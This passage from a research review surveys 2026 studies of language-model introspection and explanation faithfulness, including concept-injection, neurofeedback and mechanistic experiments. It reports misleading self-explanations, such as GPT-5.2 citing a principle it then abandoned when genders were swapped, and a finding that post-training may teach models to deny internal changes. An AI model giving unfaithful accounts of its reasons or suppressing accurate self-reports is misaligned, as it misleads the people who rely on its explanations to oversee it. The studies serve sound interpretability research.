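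*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanations of 18 more recent models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. For example, a model reads a patient's profile, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A separate predictor model then guesses what the first model will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.

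If the predictor's accuracy is $a_0$ without explanations and $a_1$ with them, the normalized gain is

$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

An improvement in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 30%, because the explanations removed 30% of the errors. Across 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model that gave the explanations. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

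Mayne and colleagues compared a model's own explanations with those from other models that had given the same answer to the original question. They report that the model's own explanations were consistently more useful for predicting its behavior, even when the other models were stronger. They take this as a sign of privileged access to self-knowledge.

A model's explanations may predict its own behaviour better than other models' explanations do because of its general habits, not self-monitoring. A model that gives a patient's age a lot of weight will tend to mention age when it explains an answer, and to change its answer when the age changes, even if it has no record of how it reached its first decision. The other models had given the same answer, perhaps for different reasons, so their explanations may describe their own habits. To test this, an experimenter could show a model somebody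 else's identical answer and ask it to explain that. If this explanation predicted the model's own behaviour equally well, the advantage would come from its general habits.

The test also concerns a model's behaviour, not its accuracy. An explanation can help someone predict that a model will call the next patient healthy without showing whether the patient is actually healthy. In this respect, the result is closer to *Looking Inward* than to the studies of correctness.

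Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictor models guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

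## Do reports about internal states depend on those states?

Mayne and colleagues could check a model's explanations only against its later behaviour. To test whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers need to know what that state was. They can measure the state and have the model predict the measurement, or change the state and ask the model whether it notices anything.

### Labels computed from activations

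In neurofeedback, a person watches a readout of their own brain activity and tries to change it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this technique to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, using sentences about moral and immoral acts. They average the model's activations at one layer over a sentence's tokens to get a vector $\bar h$. They then choose a direction $w$ in the space of activations and compute

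$$s=w^{\top}\bar h$$

Sentences with high scores get the label 1 and those with low scores get 0. A prompt shows the model many labelled sentences, without explaining the labels, and then a new sentence whose label it has to predict.

One direction came from a classifier trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate with more examples. It did best on the morality direction, and it did better on components that account for more of the variation. Its accuracy stayed well below the theoretical upper limit, and Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

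However, a model may not need to monitor anything to do this task. "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" tends to get one label and the same sentence with "hated" the other, so a reader could soon guess that the labels concern morality. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this possibility on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B by shuffling the moral labels among the sentences before training the classifier. The new direction still gave every sentence a label computed from the model's activations, but the labels were no longer related to morality. The models' accuracy fell to near the majority baseline, the score for always giving the more common label.

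For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the sentence's input embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens before the network processes them in context. With the same number of labelled examples, this classifier matched or beat the models.

The embedding result is the stronger of these findings. A direction fitted to random labels probably accounts for little of the variation in the activations, and Li and colleagues had already found that models report such directions poorly. The fall in accuracy therefore fits their view that models monitor only the most prominent directions. The embedding classifier shows that even on prominent directions, the task can be done without access to the model's internal states, though it doesn't show how the models do it.

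Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicts a fact the model knows, for instance by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measure from the activations how strongly the model represents "Paris" and "Rome", sort each measurement into three levels, and have the model predict the level. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" was right 50% and 55% of the time. The classifier had about 450 training examples and the model had only 30, so their scores are not directly comparable. But the classifier's results show that the names alone predict the levels, possibly because the levels reflect how common the names are.

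An outsider with a copy of the model could also compute all of these labels, so they can be private only under a limit on computation like the one Song and colleagues proposed.

### Can a model change its activations without changing its words?

Li and colleagues also asked models to produce activations that matched a given label. When the model wrote a new sentence, its activations moved in the right direction, but a model can achieve this just by writing a kind sentence for one label and a cruel one for the other. When the researchers supplied the sentence instead, the activations still shifted. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, point out that the model might have been planning to write something kind, and that its activations could reflect this plan even while it processed the supplied sentence.

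Their own design, from September 2026, hides which internal feature the model has to control. The model must output the same fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximize a score shown after each turn. The score comes from a probe on the model's activations. If the probe gives the sentence a 70% probability of being positive, the score is 70 in one condition and 30 in the opposite condition. A third condition gives random scores. Someone who reads the conversation can't tell which feature earns points, but the model could in principle discover it by relating the scores to its own activations.

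Aoki and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models on sentiment, morality and factual truth, at five layers. They compared the opposite scoring conditions on the probe's final output and on the model's own classification of the sentence. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a significant difference in the right direction. But all the effects were small, with standardized sizes below 0.5, and inconsistent. Qwen3 8B had 19 significant results out of 30, while the larger Qwen3 32B had 6.

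Forty-five significant results are too many to dismiss as chance, but they don't necessarily show control. More than half of them concerned sentiment, where the scores themselves may have shifted the probe's output. In the sentiment results that Aoki and colleagues plot, this output became more positive over the turns in every condition, even with random scores. The model therefore gets high scores when positivity is rewarded and low scores when negativity is. A conversation full of high scores might make the model represent any sentence more positively, even if it hasn't learned what the scores measure.

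Success on this test would be good evidence of privileged access, but Aoki and colleagues acknowledge that failure does not rule it out. A person in a brain experiment can try thinking of different things while looking at the same picture. But the models always chose the most likely next token, so their activations for the fixed sentence varied only with the preceding conversation. They therefore had little variation to help them learn what raised the score.

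### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changes a model's internal state directly. To make a vector for a concept such as bread, he records the model's activations on text about the concept and subtracts its activations on comparison text. He then adds this vector to the model's activations at one layer.

In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its activations and ask whether it detects one. Control trials use the same prompt without an injection, so no one can tell from the prompt whether a thought was injected.

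At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, notes that production models gave no false positives in 100 control trials. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

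Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate and must depend causally on that state. The influence must be internal, so the model cannot just infer its state from its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact about its state before reporting it, instead of translating the state directly into words. A model with an injected "love" vector would fail this last criterion if it answered "I am thinking about love" only because the vector made that word more likely.

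To address the final criterion, Lindsey asks the model whether there was an injection at all. A bread vector has no obvious connection to the answer "yes", so the model seems to need a further step. He acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of such a representation. He also stresses that detection usually fails, the setting is unnatural, and models may invent details, such as describing the thought as "overly intense".

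An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Godet found that steering Mistral 22B shifted its answer to whether 1 + 1 = 3 by about as much as its answer to the question about injection. He later found that the model could still detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers. A bias towards "yes" is therefore a problem for the design, but it probably doesn't fully explain the detections.

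### Why accuracy is not enough

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, which here means access that an observer who sees only the input lacks. Concept injection establishes this by design, but the label-prediction tasks do not. The other is second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my normal representation was manipulated".

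Their second condition requires more than a computation that takes internal states as input, since every layer of a language model does that. A model that classifies a film review as positive also uses its own activations, but nobody calls this introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the distinction to the one between ordinary and reflective computer programs. An ordinary program uses values in memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

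To show why accuracy cannot settle the matter, they imagine a rule that reports tampering whenever the norm of an activation vector, meaning its length, exceeds a threshold. Suppose the norm is normally between 9 and 11, and an injection adds a vector of length 10 at right angles. An activation of length 10 then becomes

$$\sqrt{10^2+10^2}\approx14.1$$

Across the normal range, the new length is between about 13.5 and 14.9, so a threshold of 12 detects every injection with no false alarms. The rule's reports are accurate and depend on the internal state, and someone who reads only the conversation can't reproduce them. But like the thermostat-style machine, the rule doesn't represent the activation as one of its own states.

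A system that monitors its internal states and one that only detects a high activation norm could give the same answers on these trials. Raising the detection rate from 20% to 100% would not help to tell them apart. Researchers need trials on which the two systems should answer differently, such as unusual text that raises the norm without an injection, or an injection that changes the activation vector's direction but not its norm. Even these trials would rule out only the norm as a cue, since the model could be using another.

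Singh and colleagues therefore want evidence about how the network produces the report. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other processes in the model should use it, for instance to make the model hedge. They admit they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

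### An injection or an unusual prompt?

Lindsey's trials contain either an injection or nothing unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything out of the ordinary. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations unchanged but uses a prompt to tell the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must bring it up in every response.

When models could report only an injection or nothing, they often reported an injection on the gaslight trials. Gemma 3 27B did so on 48.5% of them, compared with 10.9% of real injections and none of the control trials. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections with few false alarms on control trials, but they also mistook gaslight trials for injections. This result is somewhat ambiguous, because telling a model to be obsessed with apples could reasonably count as putting a thought into its mind.

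Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version with "prompt manipulation" as a third option. In their main version, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance. The table gives its answers under a slightly different prompt.

| What happened | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
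| Gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model detected injections more often than gaslight prompts but was bad at distinguishing the two. When it reported manipulation, it chose "injection" in 52% of cases after an injection and 38% after a gaslight prompt. Detection varied widely between concepts.

These results support the claim that the models respond to irregularity in general, but the test has weaknesses. A model that answers "nothing" has failed to recognise gaslight text it could have read, which might mean it misunderstood the task rather than failed to introspect. The layer where the vector is injected may also matter. Singh and colleagues used the setting that gave the best detection, which for Llama 3.1 70B was layer 2 of 80. Adding a vector so early is much like changing the input, and a later injection might be easier to tell from a prompt. Lindsey found that two of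 the introspective behaviours he tested in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were most sensitive about two thirds of the way through the network.

Singh and colleagues do not claim that passing this test would prove second-order computation. A system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from, or recognise injections by some telltale feature.

### Models detect an injection without knowing its content

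Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected injections in up to 53.9% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming the concept. Neither model gave a false positive, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, actual false-positive rates of up to about 10% and 6% are still plausible.

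When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. When the models were wrong, they guessed common, concrete and pleasant things. If they had partial access to the injected concept, we might expect wrong guesses related to it instead, such as "cake" for bread.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that detecting an injection does not depend on which concept was injected, and that models name the concept correctly because steering makes them more likely to mention it anyway. In one test, they replaced the model's earlier reply of "Ok." with the name of the concept. In Qwen, this raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points but detection by at most 11.4. In another test, they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, and correct identification dropped sharply. When a model reports an injection,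 correctly naming the concept therefore adds little evidence of introspection.

They also tested whether injections produced other false claims. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies. It said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it made either claim, but at many other layers it reported injections in another model as often as in itself. Some of the apparent detection therefore comes from a tendency to agree with strange claims of this type.

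### How an injection changes the model's answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. The researchers used a separately trained approximation of parts of the network, which divides the computation into many small features. In the layers after the injection, "evidence carrier" features respond to disturbances in particular directions and suppress later "gate" features, which normally make the model answer "No". If the injection silences enough gates, the model can report it.

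Restoring the top gates' normal activity lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity during an injection into trials without one produced false reports at rates of up to 25.1%. The gates are therefore an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

The mechanism is more than a push towards "yes" along a single direction $u$. If the model reported an injection $v$ only when $u^{\top}v$ was above some positive threshold, it could not also report $-v$, because $u^{\top}(-v)$ would be negative. For pairs of concepts that the model detected well, the researchers injected the difference between the two vectors, first in one direction and then in the other. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs. The main gate was most active without an injection and less active after a strong injection in either direction. An anomaly detector should behave roughly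 this way, so the finding does more to explain the anomaly detection that Singh and colleagues describe than to refute their account. Researchers could test whether gaslight prompts suppress the same gates.

In the open models Gemma and OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to detect injections depends on post-training, though that training was for other purposes. Gemma's base model, which has had no post-training, reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, false reports disappeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Lindsey says in Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* that the ability "emerged without training", which may be true of training on the task itself.

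Some post-training also seems to suppress detection. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn during post-training to deny having thoughts, so low detection rates may partly reflect a learned tendency not to report.

#### Reporting the position of a change

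Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, show a model ten labelled tokens, inject a concept at one of them or at none, and have the model choose one of the ten labels or "none" rather than answer yes or no. A bias towards reporting an injection would not help the model choose the right label. Averaged over six sets of labels, Qwen3 4B named the right position 54.5% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 44.3% and Gemma 3 12B 66.0%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. Without an injection, the models correctly answered "none" in 89.4%, 62.8% and 87.8% of trials respectively.

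These figures come from favourable conditions, because Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best and kept the 300 concepts the models located most accurately. Results also depended on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13.3% of trials without an injection.

The models weren't using a simple norm threshold, because accuracy fell below chance when Zou and colleagues injected random vectors with the same norm as the concept vectors. Accuracy also stayed low when they put the concept's name in the text instead of injecting its vector. This suggests that the models were not just detecting the concept, although one more word in a list of ten may not be unusual enough to count as an anomaly.

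Zou and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. A group of 32 "gate heads" influences whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help choose which position it reports. When the researchers set the gate heads' outputs to those from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs to those from an injection at another, the model usually reported the router heads' position. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs suppressed the report even when the router heads still carried the position.

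This separation shows that the report depends on an internal process in which one part supplies information and a distinct part controls whether the model reports it. But "the activations at position 6 are unusual" can still be a first-order signal. Similarly, an alarm system with a sensor in every room could have a master switch and a display of room numbers without representing its own states.

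The two accounts of the mechanism also differ on where detection happens. Disabling whole attention layers in Gemma 3 27B had little effect on detection, but Zou and colleagues found that small groups of attention heads had large effects in Gemma 3 12B and two other models. One task required a yes-or-no answer and the other a position, so models may not have a single mechanism for detecting injections.

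### Information that does not reach the answer

Ferrara altered parts of the computation in eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and asked them whether anything had changed. The models did effectively no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5007 across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials. The test could detect the ability where it existed, since a model trained specially for this task correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials.

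This null result seems to conflict with the success of Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B in locating injections, but different conditions probably explain the difference. Zou and colleagues selected the interventions that worked best, while Ferrara used a wider range of interventions during other tasks. Together, the studies suggest that small models can report a few well-chosen changes but usually don't.

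The models' activations contained information about the interventions that their reports lacked. In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated intervention strength, a linear probe detected the interventions with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score, but it was less confident in that answer after an intervention (AUROC 0.647). The drop in confidence could be a graded form of monitoring, or the intervention could have made the model less certain about everything.

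Lederman and Mahowald found a similar gap in their much larger models. When the models denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as on control trials, before later layers suppressed the difference. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. A model's failure to report a change is therefore weak evidence that nothing inside it registered the change.

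### Does anomaly detection count as introspection?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspective access if the report depends on an internal change, does not go through the model's earlier output and is not a direct translation of the change into words. On this view, Singh and colleagues' alternative explanation describes how the introspection works. Lederman and Mahowald add that content-agnostic detection fits leading theories of human introspection. They compare it to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then invent an explanation of what it was.

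Singh and colleagues agree that the researchers they criticise define introspection by what it does. But they object that terms such as "introspective awareness" suggest a dedicated ability to inspect internal states, which detecting an irregularity does not require. This objection seems right for the basic detection task. However, as they acknowledge, requiring a separate second-order process would also exclude theories in which people learn about themselves by the same inferences they use to understand others.

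The critique is also untested on the models that prompted it, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Only Anthropic can alter their activations, so Singh and colleagues could not run their gaslight condition on them. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since some open models detect injections more often than Claude does and still confuse them with prompts. In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence. The model could repeat the sentence and name the injected "thought" better than chance, so it could keep the two apart to some extent, though naming the concept may again be a side effect of steering.

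Another of Lindsey's experiments is harder to explain as generic anomaly detection. He put the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and the model described it as an accident. When he also injected a bread vector into the activations before that word, the model described the word as intentional. A detector that responds to any disturbance should have reported more irregularity after the injection, but the model reported less. The model seems to have compared the word with its earlier activations, which resembles checking its own output more than detecting an injected thought does.

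Even this comparison could be first-order, because the injected vector may simply make "bread" seem to fit the preceding text. To test this, an experimenter could mention bread earlier in the conversation without making it a likely reply. The model should accept "bread" as its own if its answer depends only on whether the word fits the context, but should still say it did not intend the word if its answer depends on what it was about to write.
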